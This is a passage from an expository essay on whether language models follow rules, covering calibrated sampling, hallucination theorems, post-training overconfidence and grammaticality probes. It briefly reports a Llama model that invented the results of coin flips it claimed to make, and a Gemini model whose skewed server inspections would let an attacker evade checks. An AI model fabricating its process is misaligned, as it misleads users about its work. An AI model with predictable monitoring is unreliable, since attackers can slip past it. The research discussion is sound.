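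If the rule is to say "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" otherwise, neither answer breaks it. A single answer can break the rule only if the rule gives that answer no probability, as with "edge". You have to look at many answers to detect any other violation.

In 200 answers you should expect 140 heads and 60 tails, give or take about 6.5 (one standard deviation, √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3)). The chi-square test turns the gap between the expected and actual counts into a single number. For 150 heads and 50 tails, it is

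$$\frac{(150-140)^2}{140} + \frac{(50-60)^2}{60} \approx 2.4$$

A sampler that follows the rule perfectly will exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of runs, so researchers usually take that as the limit. A result of 150 heads passes, but 160 heads gives 9.5, which a perfect sampler would reach about once in 500 runs. The chance of 200 heads in a row is $0.7^{200}$, or about 1 in $10^{31}$.

Small departures are much harder to detect. If someone says "heads" 72% of the time instead of 70%, the gap reaches the limit only after about 2,000 answers. The test also ignores order, so seven heads followed by three tails, repeated forever, would pass even though anyone could predict the next answer. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits in one reply, the values sometimes repeated every ten digits.

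Strictly speaking, even 200 heads in a row does not break the rule, because a perfect sampler could produce them. The rule is about the probability of each answer, and the answers drawn are only evidence of that probability. Language models are easier to study than people in this respect, because researchers who have access to a model's probabilities can read the probability of "heads" directly, without sampling any answers.

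### Whether models sample at the rates they state

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. Yet for five of the six types of distribution they tested, the model correctly identified the requested type and its numerical settings at least 90% of the time.

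Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same mismatch in GPT-4o. They asked it to choose option A with a probability of 0.7 and option B with a probability of 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two numbers, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its choice. When they asked for a 50/50 split between the first and last of five options, it always chose the first. It therefore followed the restriction to two options, which a single answer could have violated, but not the 50/50 split, which can only be checked over many answers.

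They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, so a model that always chooses A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.3. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single reply. Warning the model about its bias or giving it an algorithm to follow hardly helped.

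*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes a reply that suggests why reasoning may not help. The researchers asked a Llama 3.1 model to output 1 with a probability of 0.75. It proposed to flip a fair coin three times and output 0 only if all three landed heads, which would give 1 with a probability of 0.875. It then made up the results of the flips. This single reply does contain a mistake, but the mistake is in the reasoning, since 1 is a valid draw.

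More capable models have the problem too. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect the four servers with equal probability. In 1,024 separate calls, it inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time, so an attacker who chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. When the researchers put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, sufficiently large models could convert it into a draw from the requested distribution, but they had no reliable source of randomness of their own.

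Arabi and colleagues showed that training can reduce the gap. The difficulty is how to reward a single answer when every answer is allowed. Their method draws a group of answers and rewards each one according to how common it is among the others:

$$\text{reward} = 2 \times (\text{target probability} - \text{share of the other answers that agree})$$

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 64 answers contains 51 heads. Each "heads" agrees with 50 of the other 63 answers, or 79%. This is above the target, so each "heads" gets a reward of about −0.19, while each "tails" gets about +0.22. If only 38 of the 64 answers are heads, "heads" is too rare and earns about +0.23. After training, the probability of heads for the 0.005 coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. The method also reduced the model's excess error on types of distribution not used in training,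 but only by 36%.

These experiments are a problem for the simplest version of the view, which says that a model's rule is its output distribution. On that version, GPT-4o followed its rule perfectly when it chose A 200 times in a row. The researchers count this as a failure because they compare the output with the 70/30 split in the instruction. GPT-4o could state that split correctly, but its choices did not follow it.

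### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration is a modest achievement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless.

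A language model's probabilities could match how often people write something or how often a claim is true. Suppose 3% of writers put "could of" where standard English requires "could have". A model that gives "could of" a probability of 0.03 there matches what people write. To match standard English, it would have to give "could of" a probability of zero, which would make it worse at predicting what people write.

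When a model writes "could of", it repeats a form that some of the original writers typed by mistake, though they knew the standard one, and that others thought was correct. The second group broke a rule of standard English but followed their own. As a predictor of text, the model has made no mistake, because the probability it gave the phrase was accurate. But if you asked it to write a job application, the application now contains an error that the model produced, and it would be odd to excuse that error because 3% of applicants make it too.

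The comparison with variable rules raises a problem for the view that the rule is the whole distribution. How often people drop the t in "west side" or write "could of" depends on the context and the person. English speakers accept the dropped t in casual speech, but teachers correct "could of" in essays. The frequencies alone don't explain this difference.

The two kinds of calibration often coincide. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same factual and mathematical questions many times, grouped the replies to each question by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. When their confidence was about 70%, they were right about 70% of the time.

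Nobody had trained these models to report their confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the result to the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answers, and training should find this easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Base models often could not do this when they reasoned step by step, and their calibration was worse, as the theory predicted.

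This explanation also depends on the text containing correct answers. If 60% of the pages that discuss some question repeat a popular misconception, a model calibrated to those pages will give the misconception a probability of 0.6. Calibration to truth requires a separate standard for which answers are correct. If a model gives each of its answers to a thousand sums a probability of 0.97 and gets 970 right, it is calibrated, but arithmetic determines which answers are right. The 0.97 measures how reliable the model is at addition and is not part of the rule for addition.

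### Why a model calibrated to true text still makes false statements

Calibration to text can produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which you cannot work out from other facts.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing says that the share of observations that occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model has to give unseen birthdays about that much probability. But it can't tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so about 364/365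 of that probability goes to false statements. Nearly 20% of the birthday statements it generates will therefore be false.

The general bound has the form

$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones. The proof assumes that each document states at most one such fact, that the training data contains no falsehoods, and that there are far more false candidates than true ones. It also assumes that, given the data, all unseen candidates are about equally likely. Kalai and Vempala need this last assumption in two forms, one about which unseen statements are true and another about how often people write them. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the second, the bound becomes vacuous once the training data is large enough relative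 to the number of unseen statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to errors of every kind by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. You can turn a language model into a classifier by calling a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. Test this classifier on an equal mixture of real training texts and randomly chosen errors. They proved that

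$$\text{error rate in generation} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in classification} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ measures how far the model is from calibration at that threshold.

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in generation. If it accepts some erroneous texts, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate them. If it rejects valid texts, then some share of real text consists of items to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must generate such low-probability items about as often as they occur in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, so erroneous texts must make up the rest of that share.

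Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. They also say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be badly calibrated to ordinary text.

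Neither paper gives a reason for a model to get 68 + 57 wrong. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out once it has learned the underlying rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute many errors on systematic questions to models that represent the problem poorly. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two gives the same next-word probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Models can also copy errors from their training data, such as "could of".

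The false birthdays differ because they do not appear in the training data. A model that exactly matched the distribution of true text would never produce one. Kalai and colleagues point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models are only calibrated, which is a weaker condition. A defender of the distribution view can therefore call a false birthday an error, as long as they judge it against the distribution of the text and not the model's imperfect copy.

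### How later training changes calibration

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found the same pattern in six newer open models (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026). They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and measured the average gap between the probability a model gave its answers and how often those answers were right, where a gap of 0 would be perfect calibration.

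| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat version | Calibration gap, base | Calibration gap, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

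Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The chat format accounts for a small part of the change. Models were also more confident in the same answer when the researchers presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

Rewarding correct answers pushes a model away from matching frequencies. Suppose the evidence makes answer B 60% likely to be right and answer C 40% likely. A model that answers B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always answers B will be right 60% of the time. So the reward favours putting all the probability on one answer, even when the evidence for it is weak. Kalai and colleagues add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores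 worse than abstaining. They suggest telling models that a wrong answer loses, say, 9 points and a right one earns 1, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that developers mostly do not measure calibration, so their training degrades it.

Sampling at requested rates gets worse in a similar way. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. Its average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of the three later stages, reaching 0.44. Extra pretraining on computer code did not have this effect on a Qwen model. But the base models were not reliable samplers either. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their instruction-trained versions failed on the targets with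 five unequal options.

The argument from training therefore applies best to base models. A chatbot's probabilities began as estimates of how often people write things, but later training shifted them toward responses that earned a reward.

### A close fit to the text with the wrong answer

Even a base model that fits the text almost perfectly may get rule-governed cases wrong. Researchers often measure fit by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so a log-perplexity of 0 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

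Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied a very simple rule, copying a string of 0s and 1s. They proved that if a Transformer, the usual design for language models, confidently copies every prefix of some infinite string, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on the correct copy is close to 0. The proof covers the position encodings in common use and assumes greedy decoding.

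For example, suppose a model is copying a string of 999 zeros followed by a single 1, and it gives each zero a probability of 0.9999 but the final 1 only 0.01. It will write a 0 at the end, so its copy is wrong. Yet its log-perplexity on the correct string is only about 0.005, because the one large error is averaged over a thousand tokens. Veličković and colleagues observed the same trend in a small model they had trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together.

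They also showed that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, while another is right 85% of the time and always gives its answer 0.85. The average loss is about 0.47 for the first and 0.42 for the second. The second model does better on the measure that pretraining minimises, despite giving more wrong answers, because its probabilities match how often it is right.

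### Whether the view makes errors part of the rule

The main objection to identifying the rule with the whole distribution is that the rule would then change whenever the distribution did, so the distribution could never be wrong. If a model gives the answer 115 a probability of 0.02, its rule requires it to answer 115 in 2% of cases. If further training raised that probability to 0.5, the rule would instead require 115 in half of cases.

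A defender can reply that the standard comes from a target that the model's distribution is supposed to match. The target is a probability of 1/4 for each server in the security game, 70% heads in the coin instruction, and the habits of a community of speakers in the case of the dropped t. The model's distribution can then miss the target, as Qwen's did when it gave 0.678 to an outcome that should have had 0.005. The reply also covers ordinary rules such as addition. The target for 68 + 57 gives 125 a probability of 1 and everything else 0, so a single answer of 115 breaks the rule, without any need to count frequencies.

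The reply is good, but it gives up the claim that the rule is the model's output distribution. The rule now lies in the game, the instruction, the community or arithmetic, and the output distribution is checked against it. We also can't tell from the probabilities which target to use. If 2% of people who write out 68 + 57 forget to carry, a model that gives 115 a probability of 0.02 is exactly right about text but wrong about addition, as with "could of".

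For a base model, the text is a reasonable target because the training loss measures how well the model predicts it. For a chatbot, the target depends on what someone has asked it to do. It should give "could of" a fairly high probability when continuing a careless email in the same style, but almost none when proofreading that email.

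## The view that the rule lies behind the probabilities

A chatbot that can both imitate a careless email and proofread it seems to have learned how people write as well as what standard English allows. A rule may therefore be one of several causes of its probabilities. On this view, you have to infer the rule from the distribution. You can't read it directly from the most probable output or the whole distribution, because the probabilities also depend on other causes, such as what people tend to talk about and how often they make mistakes.

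Researchers have developed this idea most fully for grammar. A sentence can be rare because it breaks the language's rules or because hardly anyone has a reason to say it.

### Likely sentences and grammatical sentences

Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Probably nobody had said it before, yet English speakers recognize it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky concluded that if you ranked strings of words by how closely they approximate English statistically, you would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

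An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be "is", because the subject is "key", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The sentence is almost certainly more common than a grammatical one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

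Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that people can distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical, and that language models cannot. In April 2023 Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning of a sentence, "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", and asked which next word was better, "are" or "destroys". Only "destroys" agrees with "duck", but GPT-4 chose "are". Katzir accepts that later models may get such examples right, but holds that the distinction will remain "entirely foreign" to them, because any judgment they make rests on likelihood. Katzir works in the tradition of generative linguistics, in which the grammar contains no probabilities, although a learner may use probabilities to find it.

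The duck example is weak evidence because it is one reply from one model, and Katzir offers it only as an illustration. The question was also ambiguous, since a "better next word" could mean a more natural one. The general argument matters more, and it depends on whether a system that learns from likelihood can represent anything other than likelihood.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that a language model's output probabilities can encode a rule. Chomsky's example counted against the Markov models of the 1950s, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Futrell and Mahowald compare using it against today's models to citing the Wright brothers' flights as proof that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. They argue that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn language from sounds can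 represent more than sounds. A system can also have both structure and probabilities. For example, a probabilistic grammar can build sentences out of nested phrases and give each sentence a probability. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network has learned such structure.

### A sentence as a message plus possible errors

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out how a grammar could lie behind the probabilities of sentences. They suppose that a writer starts with a message, m, and then puts it into words. If this goes according to the grammar, G = 1. If the writer makes an error, G = 0. The probability of a string of words, s, adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

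$$P(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

The last factor is how often people want to express the message, the middle factor is how often they then do so grammatically or ungrammatically, and the first is how often doing so produces this particular string.

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence. "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" must therefore express different messages, even though they describe the same event. A string is grammatical if it is the correct sentence for some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

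They also need an error model, which is an assumption about how often slips occur and what form they take. In theirs, a writer goes wrong with a small probability ε, each further error is equally unlikely, and there are K possible errors at each step. An erroneous string therefore usually resembles the sentence the writer was aiming for. If a string is d errors away from the correct sentence for m, that message contributes about

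$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right)^{d} P(m)$$

to the string's probability. The formula also covers the correct sentence, for which d is 0.

Their example uses the eight strings you can make by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, people mostly write about the moon, sometimes about a moon, and rarely about several moons emerging. Suppose these messages have probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. Suppose also that ε is 0.03 and K is 3, because a writer can get any of the three words wrong. Each error then divides the probability by 100.

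| String | Grammatical? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 87.4% |
| A moon emerges | yes | 10.5% |
| The moon emerge | no | 0.87% |
| The moons emerges | no | 0.87% |
| The moons emerge | yes | 0.11% |
| A moon emerge | no | 0.10% |
| A moons emerges | no | 0.10% |
| A moons emerge | no | 0.002% |

The writers in this example know the grammar perfectly and rarely slip. Even so, "The moon emerge" is about eight times as probable as "The moons emerge", because a slip in a common message occurs more often than the correct wording of a rare one. GPT-2 also gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although it gave the three grammatical strings a higher probability on average than the other five.

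A grammatical string can also be a slip. In the table, about one in twelve occurrences of "A moon emerges" comes from a writer who meant "The moon emerges". A reader can't identify these slips from the string alone, because it is correct for one message and incorrect for the other.

### Three predictions and their tests

Linguists test language models with minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it by a single error, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". The reasoning is that both sentences express the same message, so how often people want to express it affects their probabilities equally, and any difference between them should come from the error. In the table, "The moon emerges" is 100 times as probable as "The moon emerge".

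Hu and colleagues' definition of a minimal pair requires the two sentences to differ only slightly in wording and the ungrammatical one to be a likely attempt at the same message. Their example includes "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by one letter, but nearly everyone who writes the second means one moon, not several. They give a clearer case of a badly matched pair in "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model might reasonably assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

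Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from their model. One is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together. The grammatical sentence has a probability of roughly P(m), the probability of the message it expresses, and the ungrammatical one has roughly P(m) multiplied by a small constant. Both sentences should therefore have high probabilities when the message is a likely one. If probability reflected grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability close to zero.

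They also predict that a model's probabilities should reflect how bad people judge an error to be. A person's rating of a sentence depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains. Subtracting one rating from the other within a pair removes the effect of the message, and so does subtracting one log probability from the other. The two differences should therefore correlate.

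Finally, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't compared in minimal pairs. Suppose each error makes a sentence 100 times less probable, a difference of 2 in base-ten log probability, and the log probabilities of messages follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3, so that messages commonly differ in probability by a factor of thousands. The grammatical sentence will be 100 times as probable as the ungrammatical one in every minimal pair, but if you draw one of each at random, it will be more probable only 68% of the time. If the standard deviation were 1 and the grammar stayed the same, the figure for random draws would rise to 92%.

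Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which is several hundred times larger. For Chinese they used a version of GPT-2 and a smaller Llama model. In both languages, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, though less so when the sentences differed more in meaning.

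The comparison with people used existing ratings of sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook of Chinese syntax. Larger differences in human ratings went with larger differences in log probability. This correlation should have been weaker for pairs that were less alike in meaning, and it was in English, but not clearly in Chinese.

On English minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues also pooled the sentences and measured how well the models separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones. They used the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No model exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for sentence length and word frequency.

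Most of the support for a grammar behind the probabilities comes from the minimal pairs and the agreement with human ratings. The correlation between paired sentences' probabilities is weak evidence, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have correlated probabilities in almost any language model, including one that has not learned grammar. Such a model would also separate the pooled sentences badly, so the poor AUC is compatible with a hidden grammar but is not evidence for one. The models' failures on one pair in five could reflect gaps in their grammar, or pairs whose messages were not equally common.

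### The dispute over a threshold

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, reject the use of minimal pairs. They argue that a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or does not, and that people can judge a sentence without seeing a better or worse version of it. If probabilities reflect a grasp of grammar, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for the best possible threshold for each of 13 models on two sets of sentences, but even these thresholds classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly.

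Hu and colleagues reply that their model predicts this failure, because the probability of the message obscures the threshold. In the table, for example, no cut-off separates the three grammatical strings from the rest. In fact, no threshold on raw probabilities could work. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most a billion strings can have a probability that high. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since you can always add another clause, so nearly all of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. The argument applies to any model that gives some ungrammatical string a positive probability, as every softmax model does.

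Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) continued the dispute in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They started with 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is normal but less common, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If low probability marked bad grammar, the models should have given the reversed word order the lowest probability.

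All eight models gave lower probabilities to the ungrammatical, odd and nonsensical endings than to the normal ones. In seven models, the ungrammatical and odd endings did not differ significantly in probability, and in the eighth the odd endings were less probable. The nonsensical endings were less probable than the ungrammatical ones in all eight. Leivada and colleagues compare using probability to test grammar to concluding that food is too salty because a diner looks disgusted, when the disgust could have another cause.

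That is a good argument against treating probability as a measure of grammaticality. It is a weak argument against a hidden grammar, because the model of Hu and colleagues allows for the same result. Someone who writes "water cold" probably meant "cold water", so the string has a common message and a penalty for one error. "Cold laptops" has no error in its grammar, but almost nobody wants to say that John was craving a glass of them. If the message is rarer than the error, the grammatical sentence will be the less probable of the two. (Leivada and colleagues also note that the models may have learned the order of "water cold" from languages such as Spanish, where adjectives often follow nouns.)

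Leivada and her co-authors are right that minimal pairs depend on help from the researcher, who already knows which sentence is grammatical and chooses a partner for it with nearly the same message. Without that help, you can't tell from a single probability whether a string is rare because of its message or because of an error, just as you can't tell from a product of 6 which two numbers were multiplied. But this limit applies to the probabilities, and the network computes a great deal before it produces them.

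### Looking for grammar inside the network

Hu and colleagues' predictions apply to any model that has learned a reasonably accurate distribution of text. A table that listed every string with its correct probability would pass their tests, although it would contain no messages and no grammar. To find out whether a network contains either, researchers have to examine how it computes its probabilities.

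Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a vector for each token. Li and Kim took the last layer's vector at the closing punctuation mark, and subtracted the average vector for that mark so that the mark itself would not affect the result. They then averaged these vectors for a set of grammatical sentences, $\mu^1$, and for a set of ungrammatical ones, $\mu^0$. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

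$$\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$$

They classified a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if the inner product of θ and x was positive. This kind of classifier, called a probe, classifies each sentence separately against a fixed boundary, as Leivada and her co-authors had asked, unlike a comparison of string probabilities in a minimal pair. Because the method only takes averages and subtracts them, it has little capacity to learn a grammar of its own.

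Li and Kim built a probe for each model from sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They tested it on BLiMP, a separate collection of 67 sets of minimal pairs, with each set covering one point of English grammar. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it clearly beat probes built from the same sentences with shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 13% of the sets for the smallest model to 94% for Qwen3-14B, and generally rose with model size.

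A probe counted as "successful" if it did better than chance. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly. When Li and Kim used the probes only to choose between the two sentences of a pair, the probes did worse than string probability in small models but slightly better in some large ones.

The distinction between good and bad sentences appears at the word with the error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes built from the word before the error found no difference between good and bad sentences, while probes built from the word with the error found one. A probe built from one kind of error usually worked on other kinds too, especially at the end of the sentence and in larger models, which it would not have done if it had only learned to spot mismatched verbs.

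Li and Kim tested whether their probes were detecting only probability, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable than their ungrammatical partners. They built new probes from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked probability would then classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and it should fail on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

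Plausibility had little effect either. Li and Kim took probes built from sensible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs had impossible subjects or objects. Average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Yet the separation was incomplete, since grammar probes also succeeded in about 11% of tests on other properties, such as whether an event was plausible or a statement was true. Li and Kim then removed from each probe the direction that it shared with these other properties, and it still detected bad grammar almost as well as before. Removing a direction that it shared with other grammar probes reduced it to guessing, which confirmed that the method could destroy a grammar signal.

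Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They took 50,000 sentences from a standard corpus and Project Gutenberg and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Then they trained a probe in six models to tell the originals from the copies. On English sentence collections written by linguists, the probe distinguished good grammar from bad better than string probability did, even though real grammatical errors seldom look like random deletions. It did worse than string probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility. Its scores correlated weakly to moderately with string probability, between 0.09 and 0.47.

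Wang and colleagues point out that these experiments make it hard to maintain Katzir's claim that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models. Training on likelihood alone produced internal states that separate good grammar from bad, in part independently of likelihood. But the boundary misclassifies a third of the sentences, which makes it much less reliable than a native speaker, and the experiments do not show how, if at all, the models use the distinction.

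### Whether the model uses the distinction

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it to produce its output. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a general problem for probing and notes that researchers can sometimes address it by intervening. They alter the activity that the probe identifies as representing some fact, such as a black tile on a certain square of a game board, and see whether the network's behavior changes to match.

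*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Harding that make the same distinction. A network's activity represents something only if it carries information about it and the network uses that information in its task. Harding adds that the activity must be able to misrepresent, so that errors in it can explain failures. The paper rejects this last criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still be good enough for a task. But the possibility of misrepresentation matters for rules, because a standard must be possible to violate. Li and Kim's probes do label some ungrammatical sentences as grammatical, but the fault could be in the probes rather than the model.

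Grammar that a probe can decode may not always affect a model's output. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained probes on 32 models to recover the syntactic structure of sentences, meaning which words depend on which. How well a probe did this did not predict how well the model did on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Li and Kim also found that probes and probabilities did well on different points of grammar. They conclude that some of the grammatical information in a network may never reach its output probabilities, and they leave the causal link for later work.

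Causal evidence exists for other aspects of syntax. Futrell and Mahowald cite interventions as well as probes to support their view that language models represent hierarchical structure. A direct test of the direction that Li and Kim found would be to give a model the words "The key to the cabinets", shift its internal state along that direction, and see whether the probabilities of "is" and "are" change.

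Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a model could use the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical text for more than one purpose. Li and Kim ask why training should produce this distinction, and consider an explanation that other researchers have proposed for why models distinguish true statements from false ones. True statements tend to cluster together, as do false ones, so a model that can tell them apart will predict text better. Nobody yet knows whether grammatical errors also cluster. If they do, a model that detects an error early in an email should raise its probabilities for further errors. Using its knowledge of grammar to write ungrammatically would improve the model's predictions, but it would be a strange way to follow a rule.

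### Whose slips the error model describes

In the error model of Hu and colleagues, a human writer has something to say and usually says it grammatically, but sometimes slips. The language model only estimates how probable the resulting strings are. If it gives "The key to the cabinets are" some probability, this may accurately reflect how often writers make the mistake.

Suppose writers use "are" after "The key to the cabinets" 5% of the time, a base model gives "are" a probability of 5%, and the system samples it. A person who wrote "are" would have slipped, because they were trying to make the verb agree with "key". The model would have slipped in the same way only if it had been following the agreement rule and something interfered. The equation gives no reason to think this happened, since it is equally consistent with a model that has no message of its own and has only learned how often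 people get this verb wrong.

A model can likewise drop a carry because it is copying a mistake people make in sums. The noisy carries that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B are more likely to be the model's own mistakes, because they arise within its calculation.

One way to look for such slips in grammar is to compare a model with its training text. If writers mistakenly use "are" 5% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 12%, the writers' mistakes cannot account for the extra seven percentage points. These might come from noise in how the model applies the agreement rule. They might also come from a cruder pattern the model has learned, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun, in which case "are" would be correct under that pattern.

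## The view that no distribution can fix a rule

You can describe a model's extra uses of "are" after "The key to the cabinets" as slips only if you assume that the model is following the agreement rule. Some philosophers would say that however many of a model's probabilities you know, you can never determine from them which rule it is following.

### The argument from error

This view draws on Kripke's argument against the theory that people's dispositions determine what they mean. Someone who never carries when adding, for example, gets 28 for 19 + 19. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you can call that answer a mistake only if you already know that the speaker means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

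You can reconcile the probabilities for 68 + 57 (0.97 for 125, 0.02 for 115 and 0.01 for everything else) with any rule, as long as you also choose an error model to match. Knowing that some answers are rare therefore doesn't identify the rule.

| Rule the model supposedly follows | Correct answer | Share of outputs that are slips | What the slips would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 125 | 3% | mostly dropped carries |
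| Adding without carrying | 115 | 98% | mostly carrying by mistake |
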